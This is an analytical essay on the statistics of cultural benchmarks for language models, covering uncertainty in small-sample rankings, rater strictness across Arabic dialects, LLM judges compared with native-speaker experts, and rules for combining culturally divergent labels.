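The Saudi study ranks four models by their average score over the 31 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of such an average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For Kimi K3 it is 22.7 / √31 = 4.1 percentage points. The study reports the other columns in this table:

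| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Standard error | Score weighted by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 22.7 | 4.1 | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 33.7 | 6.1 | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 16.6 | 3.0 | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 29.2 | 5.2 | 43.0% |

The top three means are within 2.4 points of each other, which is less than any of the standard errors, so their order could easily change with another 31 prompts of the same kind.

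A single prompt can change which of two models ranks higher. On a question about a traditional kind of men's footwear, Kimi K3 scored 62% and GPT-5.6 scored −45%. Without that prompt, GPT-5.6 would lead by about 3 points instead of trailing by half a point. Penalties make such swings more likely, because a score can fall far below zero but can't rise above 100%.

The last column divides all the points a model earned by all the points available, so prompts with a higher maximum count for more. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues write that the ranking is the same under both methods, but in their figures Kimi K3 ranks first under one and GPT-5.6 under the other.

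The proper test is a paired comparison, because all four models answered the same prompts. It takes the difference between two models' scores on each prompt and asks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. If some prompts are hard for every model, that difficulty cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B, where r is the correlation between their scores:

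SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Kimi K3 leads Claude Opus 5 by 10.4 points. If their scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of that lead is 6.6, and the lead is not significant at the 5% level because it would have to exceed about 13 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error drops to 4.8 and the threshold to about 9.3, so the lead would be significant. The study doesn't report these correlations, but Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues say they are releasing the scored rubrics, which would let others calculate them.

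Even a paired test would be approximate with so few prompts. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks with right-or-wrong questions and found that the usual error bars were too narrow. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

Both Perle studies also used only one response per prompt, though a model may answer differently the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation between answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest difference Wang could reliably detect was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers. In the Saudi study, an expert would have to read each additional answer and write its penalties.

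The data are stronger evidence that the models differ in consistency than that one outranks the other. GPT-5.6's scores were twice as spread out as Gemini 3.7's, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance than the two-point gap between their averages. GPT-5.6 also had three negative scores, compared with Gemini's one. Someone choosing a model for Saudi customers might reasonably care more about those failures than about the average.

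### Strict and lenient experts

In the Arabic study, all three models did much better on Egyptian prompts than on Iraqi ones. These averages combine the study's cultural and linguistic prompts:

| Model | Iraqi prompts | Egyptian prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.3% | 79.8% |
| Muse Spark | −22.9% | 68.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | −8.6% | 13.9% |

Iraqi experts marked the Iraqi responses and Egyptian experts marked the Egyptian ones. Abdoli and colleagues reviewed the marking and concluded that the Egyptian experts were more lenient. The Egyptian experts wrote fewer and lighter criteria and passed responses more readily. The higher Egyptian scores therefore may not mean that models know Egyptian Arabic better, even though their training text probably contains more of it.

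Fewer penalties could also mean that the responses were better, so the researchers compared types of error. Cultural misattribution was about 117 times as frequent in the Iraqi data as in the Egyptian data, and ambiguous framing was about 39 times as frequent. Ambiguous framing covers responses that mislead without being false, for example by using the wrong register. An expert has to notice such errors and decide that they matter. Hallucination, which the researchers consider an objective error, was only 1.7 times as frequent. Abdoli and colleagues argue that if the models simply knew less about Iraq, hallucination should show a large gap too.

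The Saudi data help to put these ratios in context. The table gives the number of errors per 100 responses, with the Egyptian figures worked out from the ratios:

| Error type | Iraqi | Egyptian | Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural misattribution | 174 | about 1.5 | 13 |
| Ambiguous framing | 174 | about 4 | 140 |
| Hallucination | 141 | about 83 | 42 |

The Egyptian rates correspond to roughly 3 misattributions and 9 framing errors in 203 responses. These counts seem implausibly low, given that Grok's 65 Egyptian responses contained 106 hallucinations and averaged 13.9%. The Saudi experts marked newer models than the Iraqi experts did, but recorded framing errors almost as often.

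The experts may also have used the tags differently. If a response gives an Egyptian word a meaning it has only in Morocco, one expert might record a misattribution and another a hallucination. The banknote rubric itself tags similar errors differently, counting a wrong name for the 25,000 note as a misattribution and a wrong name for 50,000 dinars as a hallucination. If the Egyptian experts tagged most false statements as hallucinations, the 117-fold gap would be weak evidence of a difference in stringency. The tag doesn't affect a response's score, so different tagging habits couldn't explain the gap in scores either.

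Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe a statistical method for separating a rater's severity from the quality of what they rate. For pass-or-fail marks, the model behind it simplifies to:

log-odds of a pass = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater

They applied the full version to 15 people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, and the correction changed the ranking of the sources. The correction worked because the raters' assignments overlapped. Most raters rated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and some summaries had more than one rater.

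The Arabic data have no such overlap, because one expert marked each response and each group of experts saw only its own dialect. If every Iraqi response were one unit better and every Iraqi expert one unit more severe, the formula would predict the same marks. No analysis of the existing marks can therefore distinguish strict experts from weak responses. The prompts also differ between dialects, so the Iraqi ones may be harder.

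Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't attribute the gap to the models' knowledge. They propose that experts from both communities mark a shared set of responses. This should work for self-contained criteria, such as the names of the banknotes. But an Egyptian expert would struggle to judge whether Iraqi phrasing sounds natural, and how strictly an expert marks probably matters most for judgements of that kind. People who grew up with both dialects could mark those criteria, if the researchers can find such people.

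### The five LLM judges

The Arabic study also tested whether language models could mark the responses. Each of five LLM judges received the prompt, the response, and the rubric with its weights. No judge marked responses from a model made by its own company. The mean deviation is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's, in percentage points. The signed error also shows the direction of the difference, so a positive value means the judge scored higher than the expert.

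| Judge | Mean deviation | Signed error | Deviation on cultural prompts | Deviation on linguistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | −1.1 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 | +3.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.4 | +6.1 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.4 | +6.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0 | +2.0 | 15.4 | 10.6 |

Four of the five judges were lenient on average, and all five were further from the experts on cultural prompts. One small disagreement can produce a deviation of about 10 points. On the banknote rubric, a judge that wrongly passed only the dialect criterion would be off by 4/37, or 10.8 points. The measure also misses disagreements that cancel out, as when a judge wrongly passes one 10-point criterion and wrongly fails another.

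Abdoli and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that leniency and deviation are the same failure on a rubric with many penalties. If every error were lenient, the first two columns would be equal. Grok's average deviation of 13.0 points consists of 7.5 points of marking too high and 5.5 of marking too low, so it was more erratic than lenient. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) likewise found that nine LLMs differed from human raters of hate speech in more than severity. The LLMs also used the rating scale differently and reacted to the order of the questions.

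The study doesn't show how closely two experts would agree, because only one expert marked each response. For *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues found that two experts marking the same responses reached an average kappa of 0.59. The best LLM judge agreed with experts at 0.61, so a better judge could hardly have scored much higher. Without a similar figure for Arabic, we can't tell whether a deviation of 10 points is as good as a second expert would manage or much worse.

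A bigger problem is that Abdoli and colleagues withheld the experts' verdicts from the judges but gave them the penalty criteria the experts had written for each response. Experts wrote a penalty only when they had found the error, so a judge that answered "Error Present" to every penalty without reading the response would have matched the experts on all of them. The judges only had to confirm errors, which is much easier than finding them unaided.

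This design also makes judges look lenient. A judge can disagree with the experts on a penalty criterion only by failing to confirm the error, which always raises the score. On positive criteria, it can err in either direction. A judge with no tendency to leniency would therefore still have a positive signed error if it made occasional random mistakes on penalties and its mistakes on positive criteria balanced out. GPT-5.4's signed error was slightly negative, so it must have been stricter than the experts on positive criteria, by enough to outweigh any penalties it missed.

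The automated judge also saves only some of the work, because an expert has to read each response and write down its mistakes before the judge starts. To mark new responses without an expert, a company would have to let the judge write the penalties, which the study doesn't test.

Abdoli and colleagues may be right that implicit criteria, which rely on a native speaker's knowledge, cause the gap between cultural and linguistic prompts. Judging whether a phrase sounds Iraqi is probably harder for a model than checking a verb form, and in the banknote rubric, one mistake on the 4-point dialect criterion is more than enough to explain a gap of 2 to 5 points.

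But other differences between the two groups of prompts could have the same effect. Cultural prompts may have lower maximum scores, which would make each disagreement change the percentage more. A 4-point disagreement changes the score by 10.8 percentage points on the banknote prompt, but by 6.9 on a prompt with a maximum of 58. The experts may also be less consistent on cultural prompts, and their inconsistency would count as deviation by the judge. The mix of dialects also differs slightly, since 72% of the cultural prompts are Egyptian, compared with 64% of the linguistic ones.

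The study's data would allow a direct test of this explanation, because every criterion has an explicitness tag, an expert verdict and judge verdicts. Within the cultural prompts, more frequent disagreement between judges and experts on implicit criteria than on explicit ones would support the explanation. The test would be fairest using only the positive criteria, because the judges received the experts' answers to the penalties.

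## What should be done when raters from different cultures disagree?

A rubric is usually tested by having several people apply it and checking how often their scores match. Low agreement normally means the raters were careless or the criteria were unclear. With cultural criteria, it can also mean the raters expect different things, in which case better training or wording won't make them agree.

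### Telling the causes apart

Suppose two Koreans disagree about whether an email is "polite enough for a manager". One of them may have been tired and misread it. They may take "polite enough" in different senses, one as "not rude" and the other as "fully respectful". Or one works at a bank and the other at a start-up, and their managers expect different things. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a labelling error as a sum:

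error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + momentary lapse

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers two versions of its model. The first assumes that each item has one right answer. The second, for value-laden tasks, lets the right answer differ from rater to rater, so a banker and a start-up employee who give different labels could both be correct. The paper doesn't assume that either version always applies, and includes a method for judging which one fits a set of labels better.

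Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to check, because a careless rater will often label the same item differently the second time. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, checked for it in a study of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. On 450 hidden test comments with clear answers, each rater was right at least 95% of the time. On 96 repeated comments, raters matched their own earlier label 93.4% of the time. Yet the three raters disagreed on 34% of the comments.

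Lapses alone would produce far fewer splits. If raters shared the same views and each label had a chance f of being a lapse, a rater's two labels for one comment would differ with probability 2f(1 − f). Setting that to 6.6% gives f = 3.4%, and three such raters would split on about 10% of comments. The other 24 percentage points must come mostly from differences between raters that persist from one day to the next. For example, one Moroccan rater called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

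Having raters mark the same responses again can't show whether a lasting disagreement comes from different values or from an unclear criterion, since a rater may misread the criterion the same way every time. To find out, the rubric maker has to ask raters for their reasons, rewrite the criterion and have them mark the responses once more.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters contradict their own earlier labels | More labels per item, or other raters |
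| Unclear criterion | Raters in every community split, and their reasons show different readings | Rewrite the criterion |
| Difference between communities | Each community largely agrees within itself but not with the other | Decide whose standard applies |
| Difference within a community | Raters are consistent, and the split survives a rewrite | Report the split |

Real differences of opinion between raters seem to be common even in data that isn't about culture. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the study attributed less than a quarter of those cases purely to error.

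### Twelve countries and eleven questions

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, whether an AI's response showed a risky behaviour, such as political bias or stereotyping. Mukherji works at Centific, which sells data services to AI developers. Each rater marked 31 short scenes, for a total of 1,860 labels. The scenes tested 11 questions about where a behaviour begins, such as whether helping with a practical task counts as validating the belief behind it.

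In a scenario for the Philippines, a user suspects *usog*, a folk explanation of illness. The AI names medical causes first but agrees to log a visit alongside the symptoms. Raters chose "yes", "partially" or "no", each paired with a prewritten reason. The reason for "partially" was that keeping the log still lends the folk belief some legitimacy.

Only one of the 11 questions drew the same majority label in all 12 countries. When a scene invoked a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said that the AI was stereotyping, while majorities in the other countries chose "partially" or "no". Ayad and colleagues say that four questions drew directly opposing labels, but according to their chart caption, eight drew all three labels. These two counts are hard to reconcile, because any question that drew all three labels must have drawn both "yes" and "no".

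These results are weak evidence of cultural difference, because raters in different countries read different texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a separate set of 31 scenes for each country, 372 in total, along with the reasons attached to the answers. Nigerian raters may be stricter about stereotypes, or the Nigerian scenes may have contained worse ones. Everything was also in English, so the raters in Egypt and France were probably unusual for their countries.

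Having few labels per country also makes it less likely that all 12 majorities will match. Suppose everyone, in every country, had a 60% chance of answering "yes" and otherwise answered "no". With 15 labels per country, slightly more than the study had for each question, the majority in each country would be "yes" 79% of the time. All 12 countries would then agree only about 6% of the time (0.79 to the power of 12). If the chance of a "yes" were 80%, they would agree about 95% of the time. Unanimity on only one question out of 11 could therefore occur without any cultural difference, if opinion everywhere is fairly evenly divided.

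Raters often disagreed with others from their own country. Agreement within countries, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from .54 in Nigeria to .10 in France, and was .28 overall. A French majority label is therefore a poor predictor of what another five French people would choose. A fairer test would give all 60 raters one common set of scenes as well as the local ones.

### Did the behaviour change, or the standard?

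Ayad and colleagues tested 13 models in simulated conversations, with and without a cultural setting, and had Gemini 3 Flash score each behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 for political bias without a cultural setting, but averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries used as settings. Ayad and colleagues conclude that tests without cultural context poorly predict how a model behaves in a particular country.

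But the cultural context changed both the scenarios and the judge's instructions, so the drop has at least three possible explanations. The model may be more even-handed about Egyptian politics than American politics. The scenarios with a cultural setting may have been less provocative, since they brought in religion and colonial history, while those without one dealt with the American divide between conservatives and progressives. Or the judge may have applied a more lenient standard once its instructions mentioned a country.

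Political-bias scores fell for 11 of the 13 models when the cultural setting was added, which suggests a common cause. The scenarios may have been milder or the judge more lenient, though the models could also share a tendency. An easy check would be to score the same conversations twice, with and without the cultural instructions to the judge. Any difference between the two scores would come from those instructions, and the rest of the drop from the scenarios or the models.

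The 6-point drop is also the largest among the 78 combinations of model and behaviour. Each score without a setting is based on nine conversations, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero for 64 of the 78 combinations.

### Two groups that each agree among themselves

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a difference between communities, because both groups of raters judged the same items. Its benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American content and half with Chinese. For each image, raters answer a question of taste or appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. A convenience-store meal, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh and reliable food to many people in mainland China.

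Five American and five Chinese raters scored every image. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a typical image. Carelessness or a vague question can't explain much of this disagreement, because raters agreed within each group (Krippendorff's alpha was .86 among the Americans and .74 among the Chinese). Both groups also agreed on which images looked American and which looked Chinese, so they recognised what they saw but valued it differently. Someone who pooled all ten raters would have found low agreement and might have discarded the questions as unreliable.

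Lee and colleagues chose contested items on purpose, so the correlation of −.12 does not estimate how often Americans and Chinese disagree. Under their definition, 360 of the 626 items are contested, and on the other 266 both groups gave clearly high or clearly low ratings. The raters also had to be fluent in both cultures, which probably made the two groups more alike than typical Americans and Chinese are.

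Much of the disagreement seems to be about whole classes of image. American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters favoured the Chinese images by 0.85. Within narrower sets of items, the two groups agreed slightly on which items were better, with correlations from .04 to .39.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often cultural groups disagree on ordinary data. It reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings, sorting raters' countries into four groups by two World Values Survey scales: traditional versus secular values, and survival versus self-expression values. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one group. With a stricter cut-off, the figure fell to about 3%, so some of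 the 10% is probably due to chance.

In six of the eight datasets, culture predicted ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and ethnicity, but it explained only about 5% of the variation between raters. Differences between individuals were much larger, so a rater's country poorly predicts their judgement.

### Four ways to combine the labels

After removing disagreement caused by careless rating or bad wording, evaluators still have to turn the rest into a score. Suppose a user asks in English for an email declining a manager's dinner invitation, and the prompt doesn't say where the manager is from. In this example, whose labels are all invented, five Korean and five American raters mark three drafts on the criterion "polite enough to send to a manager". Draft A is short and blunt. Draft B has a seasonal greeting and a long apology, which some of the American raters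 find evasive. Draft C gives a brief apology and a reason.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans who pass it | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Americans who pass it | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Pooled majority** | Pass (6 of 10) | Pass (7 of 10) | Pass (7 of 10) |
| **Unanimous consensus** | No pass | No pass | No pass |
| **Separate standards** | Fails in Korea, passes in the US | Passes in Korea, fails in the US | Passes in both |
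| **Full distribution** | 20% Korean, 100% American | 100% Korean, 40% American | 60% Korean, 80% American |

Under a **pooled majority** rule, all three drafts pass, including one that four of the five Korean raters rejected. The rule is easy to apply, gives one result, and works well when there is a right answer that raters sometimes miss. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time.

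For matters of taste or custom, however, the result depends on how many raters come from each culture. With ten Koreans and five Americans voting at the same rates, Draft A would get 7 votes out of 15 and fail. In one case from Saakyan and colleagues, none of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries were offended by a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries were. A majority vote across all 13 raters would label the comment inoffensive.

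A minority within a country is represented even less well. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 20% of them from a minority, with five labels per item. When the groups disagree on an item, a majority vote of five people drawn from such a population gives the minority's answer only about 6% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. Their statistical model, also called NUTMEG, instead estimates one answer for each group and a reliability score for each rater, so it can discount careless labels without discarding the minority's view. In the simulations it recovered most of the minority's answers, but fewer than the majority's. About a third of five-person panels would contain no minority rater. The model assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they paid attention, but the persistent splits among Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters suggest that attentive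 people in the same group often disagree.

Under **unanimous consensus**, no draft passes. A benchmark can count that as three failures or drop the drafts as undecided, which would leave it with no result for this email. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses a similar rule to select its test items. Two native speakers check each item for their country, and a single "no" on any basic check removes it. *JuICE* similarly keeps an error only if a second native speaker confirms it.

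Requiring consensus makes sense for checking that a prompt is well formed, or when a false accusation would do serious harm. As a filter on cultural judgements, it removes many of the cases a cultural benchmark is meant to test. It would delete 34% of the comments in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study and probably raise scores, because their models made more errors on comments that had split the raters. Unanimity also gets harder with more raters. If each rater independently has a 90% chance of passing a response, five will all pass it 59% of the time and ten only 35% of the time, so a benchmark with more raters would pass fewer responses.

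With **a separate standard for each community**, Draft A fails in Korea and passes in the United States, which is useful to someone who knows where the manager works. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting for LLM judges, with one agreement figure per group of raters, and warn against using the results to rank cultures by correctness.

Separate standards require more raters, and a small group's verdict can easily change from one panel to the next. If 60% of Korean office workers would accept Draft C, a majority of a new panel of five would still reject it 32% of the time. One group may also be stricter in general without having different norms, as may have been true of the Iraqi experts in Abdoli and colleagues' study. To check for this, both groups can rate the same set of items with clear answers. If they agree on those and differ only on the contested items, general strictness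 is a less likely explanation.

When a response has to serve both communities, a benchmark could require it to pass in each. Only Draft C would pass in both, though neither group liked it best. A model trained to meet this standard might learn to write bland emails that neither group objects to.

Separate standards also raise the question of whether a local majority should decide everything. Raters might fail an answer because it tells a woman how to file for divorce, and a benchmark maker may reasonably refuse to treat that as a fault. One approach is to ask about harm and custom separately, as *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) does in a benchmark for six Asian countries. Three local raters mark a sample of responses, and the majority decides. For example, advice to give someone a clock is safe but inappropriate in Chinese contexts, where the phrase for giving a clock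 sounds like one for attending a funeral. A rubric could apply some criteria on harm everywhere and let the standard vary for criteria on custom. Asking separately also removes disagreements that arise only because some raters were judging harm and others custom.

**The full distribution of labels.** The benchmark keeps the vote shares and doesn't force a verdict. This preserves the most information, including the one Korean who accepted Draft A. It also allows credit for a judge that predicts how divided people will be. Bazaid and Zubiaga measure the gap as:

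distance = 2 × |actual share − predicted share|

Of the Korean raters, 60% passed Draft C. A judge that outputs only "pass" is treated as predicting 100%, so its errors on the pass and fail shares add up to 0.8. A judge that predicts a 70% pass rate has a total error of 0.2.

A distribution of ratings still has to be broken down by community. Drafts B and C both have a 70% pass rate when the groups are pooled, although most Americans rejected B and accepted C. Anyone who needs a decision must also choose a cut-off. All three drafts fail if objections from a quarter of either group are enough to fail a draft, but Draft C passes if approval from half of each group is enough to pass one.

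The bigger difficulty is collecting enough labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that benchmarks typically collect three to five labels per item. They simulated a comparison between a model that matches human raters and a copy with 30% of its answers scrambled. On two of their three datasets, measures based on the whole distribution usually worked best with 40 to 100 labels per item. Some of these measures could detect the difference with 1,000 labels in total, but at 100 labels per item, that is only ten items. Ten emails might be enough to tell two models apart, but they would cover very little of Korean office life.

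The rule for combining votes should depend on the criterion and the intended reader. A pooled majority is fine for judging whether an email gives the right date. For judging its politeness, only Korean raters' votes matter if the prompt names a Korean manager as the recipient. If the prompt names nobody, it is most honest to report each community's vote shares, and any single verdict should come with the rule that produced it. If a benchmark publishes every label along with the rater's background, others can apply a different rule.

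### Who counts as a member of the community?

Every rule except a simple pooled vote requires someone to decide who belongs to which community, and researchers draw the line in different places.

| Study | Who could take part | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bazaid and Zubiaga | Citizens who were born in the country and live there | Leaves out immigrants and emigrants |
| Ayad and colleagues | People with a national or ethnic tie to the country | May mix residents with people abroad |
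| Lee and colleagues | Americans and mainland Chinese fluent in both cultures | Leaves out people who know only one culture |

Bazaid and Zubiaga adopted their strict rule after a first pilot that checked only where participants lived. Some participants' labels differed sharply from the rest, including those of a person with a different nationality. The stricter rule makes each group easier to describe, but tightening the rules because some people disagreed also risks making a community look more united than it is.

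Saakyan and colleagues prefer to classify raters by country of birth or longest residence rather than current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have absorbed local norms. They trust nationality less, since people with two passports may report whichever nationality pays more on a labelling platform. Combining countries into regions also makes the categories crude. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, groups Pakistan with the Middle East because of its religion but leaves Bangladesh and Indonesia with South Asia, and acknowledges that this is "not a neutral geographic fact".

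Raters' sex and age can matter as much as their nationality. Each of Bazaid and Zubiaga's three groups had two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31. Under majority vote, the woman's opinion on what is sexist had no effect whenever the two men agreed. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which had people rate images of their own culture, raters aged 45 and over tended to give lower scores than younger ones. A panel of people in their twenties might therefore pass responses that older raters from the same culture would reject.

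Some researchers now recruit by region within a country. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka, in the south, and Punjab, in the north. They avoided capitals and the largest Indian cities. Students looked for harmful output from image generators and explained each harm. Some in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft, a harm that a rater in California would be unlikely to notice. The Indian prompts also formed distinct clusters around religion. Because the participants were students, they varied by region but not much in age or education.

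Another option is to recruit raters by lived experience. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) selected 104 people in Canada and the United States according to whether they had lived experience of immigration, religion or issues of gender and sexuality. Half were supposed to have no such experience, but seven of those 52 later reported that they did, including five of the 12 people in the comparison group for religion. Going by these reports, the sign-up form had misclassified 42% of that group, and a study that relied on the form would have understated any difference between religious and non-religious raters.

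The number of raters needed grows quickly when a study covers several traits at once. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Saakyan and colleagues advise adding their four cultural groups to such a design. That would make 120 combinations and require 2,760 raters at 23 people each. The design still wouldn't distinguish Karnataka from Punjab, or a bank in Seoul from a start-up.

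## Can a language model apply the rubric in place of local raters?

Most benchmark makers can't recruit thousands of local raters, so many use an LLM judge. A judge can mark a million responses cheaply, but its marks are useful only if they resemble those local people would give. Two earlier results are discouraging. CCBench's judge agreed with each of two human raters less often than the raters agreed with each other. In Abdoli and colleagues' Arabic study, the judges' scores differed from the expert's by an average of 10 to 13 points, even though the judges had the expert's list of errors. Neither study clearly shows which kinds of error a judge misses.

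### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* addresses this by dividing errors into thin and thick ones. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) made this distinction in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, a study of AI-generated images. They argue that thin evaluations alone can't measure how well an image represents a culture, and they call for using both kinds, adopting more interpretive methods, and rethinking whose expertise counts.

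For written text, *JuICE* uses seven categories, plus an eighth for plain errors of logic:

| Category | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | Calls soy milk *kacang kedelai*, which is Indonesian for soybean |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | Names a degree that the Indonesian university doesn't offer |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | Uses the English phrase "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean students |
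| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Fills a pizza cone with *capcay*, a stir-fry with a wet sauce |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | Treats "religious activities" in Indonesia as another term for Islamic study |
| Cultural connotation error | Thick | Describes the scent of jasmine in Indonesia as a sign of peace |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | Lists Indonesia's minority religions but omits Catholicism and Confucianism |

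The coffee shop in the Bangladeshi story is also a thick error, because nothing about it is false. The jasmine error involves spirits as well as funerals. According to the annotation, a sudden smell of jasmine suggests to many Indonesians, especially Javanese people, that a spirit is present.

The boundary between thin and thick errors isn't always clear. An incomplete list of Indonesia's six official religions counts as a thick error, even though anyone can look them up. Two people who sorted a sample of errors into the categories agreed with a kappa of .59. The model that sorted the full set agreed with people at .56.

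### How people and models found the errors

Three models wrote the 1,050 responses, a mix of stories, creative ideas and how-to advice. Each of seven combinations of country and language has 150 responses: American English, plus English and the main local language for South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Another model then corrected the grammar so that small errors wouldn't dominate the results.

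Two native speakers from a group of 44 and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then independently marked errors in each response. People marked 2.3 errors per response on average, compared with 4.9 for Gemini and 3.3 for GPT. Next, each person checked the errors that the other person and the models had marked. An error stayed in the dataset only if all its human validators agreed, which left 7,470 error spans (marked passages).

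Validators agreed with 76% of the errors marked by another person and 89% of those marked by a model, averaged over the seven combinations. Agreement between people was lowest, at 64%, for the American responses, where 70% of the errors people found were thick. Thick errors are probably easier to dispute, so the unanimity rule may have removed more of them.

### What the judges found and missed

The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. A passage highlighted by a model counts as a match if the words it shares with a validated passage make up more than 20% of all the words in the two passages combined, counting shared words once. For example, if the validated passage is "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace", highlighting "The scent of jasmine" counts as a match because it shares 4 of 9 words, or 44%, while highlighting only "jasmine" falls short at 11%. The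 model's reason for objecting to the passage doesn't affect whether it counts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1, at .51, with a precision of .46 and a recall of .55. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of .50. The measured precision is probably too low, because any objection missing from the list of validated errors counts as a false alarm, and the paper acknowledges that the list is incomplete. When validators looked directly at the objections of the older Gemini 3 Pro, they agreed with 89% of them, though people may accept an objection too readily when it comes with a plausible explanation. The true precision of Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore probably between 46% and 89%. To measure it, local people would have to check the model's new objections.

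Recall is easier to interpret, but it may be inflated for newer Gemini and GPT judges because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped propose the errors. On the errors that people had found, the best recall was .48, from Gemini 3 Flash, which reached .58 on the full set. Some of this drop may instead be due to the types of error people found. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors found by people, compared with 39.1% of those proposed by Gemini and 24.0% of those proposed by GPT.

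The best F1 on the errors people found was .26. F1 is less informative than recall here, because a judge loses precision whenever it finds a genuine error that only a model had proposed.

The clearest result is the difference between categories. The table gives the range of recall among the six judges with the best F1 scores:

| Category | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | .36 | .72 |
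| Cultural inaccuracy | .38 | .69 |
| Cultural connotation error | .25 | .55 |
| Cultural specificity error | .28 | .47 |
| Cultural missingness | .19 | .31 |

Even the best of these judges missed more than two-thirds of the missing cultural context when highlighting errors. Recall for missing context was also low, at .10 to .31, when judges only had to label whether a given sentence contained an error. This suggests that the misses were not mainly omissions that a judge had detected but marked in the wrong passage.

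The results by country don't show which cultures the judges understand best. Average F1 was lowest for American responses (.21) and highest for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali (.42). The Bengali responses contained many plain language errors, which are easier to find, while half of the errors in the American ones were thick.

### Fact-checking and better instructions

Two older methods detect even fewer of these errors. One checks only whether a response agrees with a single recorded norm, so it can miss errors in the rest of the response. Of 210 responses, the 98 that passed this check still contained an average of 6.1 validated errors each, compared with 8.6 for those that failed.

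The other method extracts factual claims from a response and searches for evidence to support them. It reached an F1 of .20 with Wikipedia and .12 with Google Search. It found no support in Wikipedia for 73% of the claims, often because there was no relevant entry, so it raised many false alarms. With Google Search, it found support for most claims, including true ones that the response had misused. For example, it accepted one response's correct description of *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief. But the response tied *han* to mourning at funerals, while Korean readers understand the idea much more broadly.

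Telling a judge about thick errors helps a little. The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions of the categories and examples of each. Its recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, while its overall precision fell from .60 to .52. With 1,000 validated errors to find, these figures mean roughly the following:

| | Passages marked | Matches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
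| Without guidance | 569 | 340 | 229 |
| With definitions and examples | 739 | 385 | 354 |

Only about a quarter of the extra objections matched a validated error, so much of the change may come from a lower threshold for objecting. F1 rose from .43 to .44, less than it varied between versions of the prompt. For two Gemini judges, recall also rose but F1 fell slightly. Guidance is therefore useful when a person will check the judge's objections, but less so when the objections go straight into a score.

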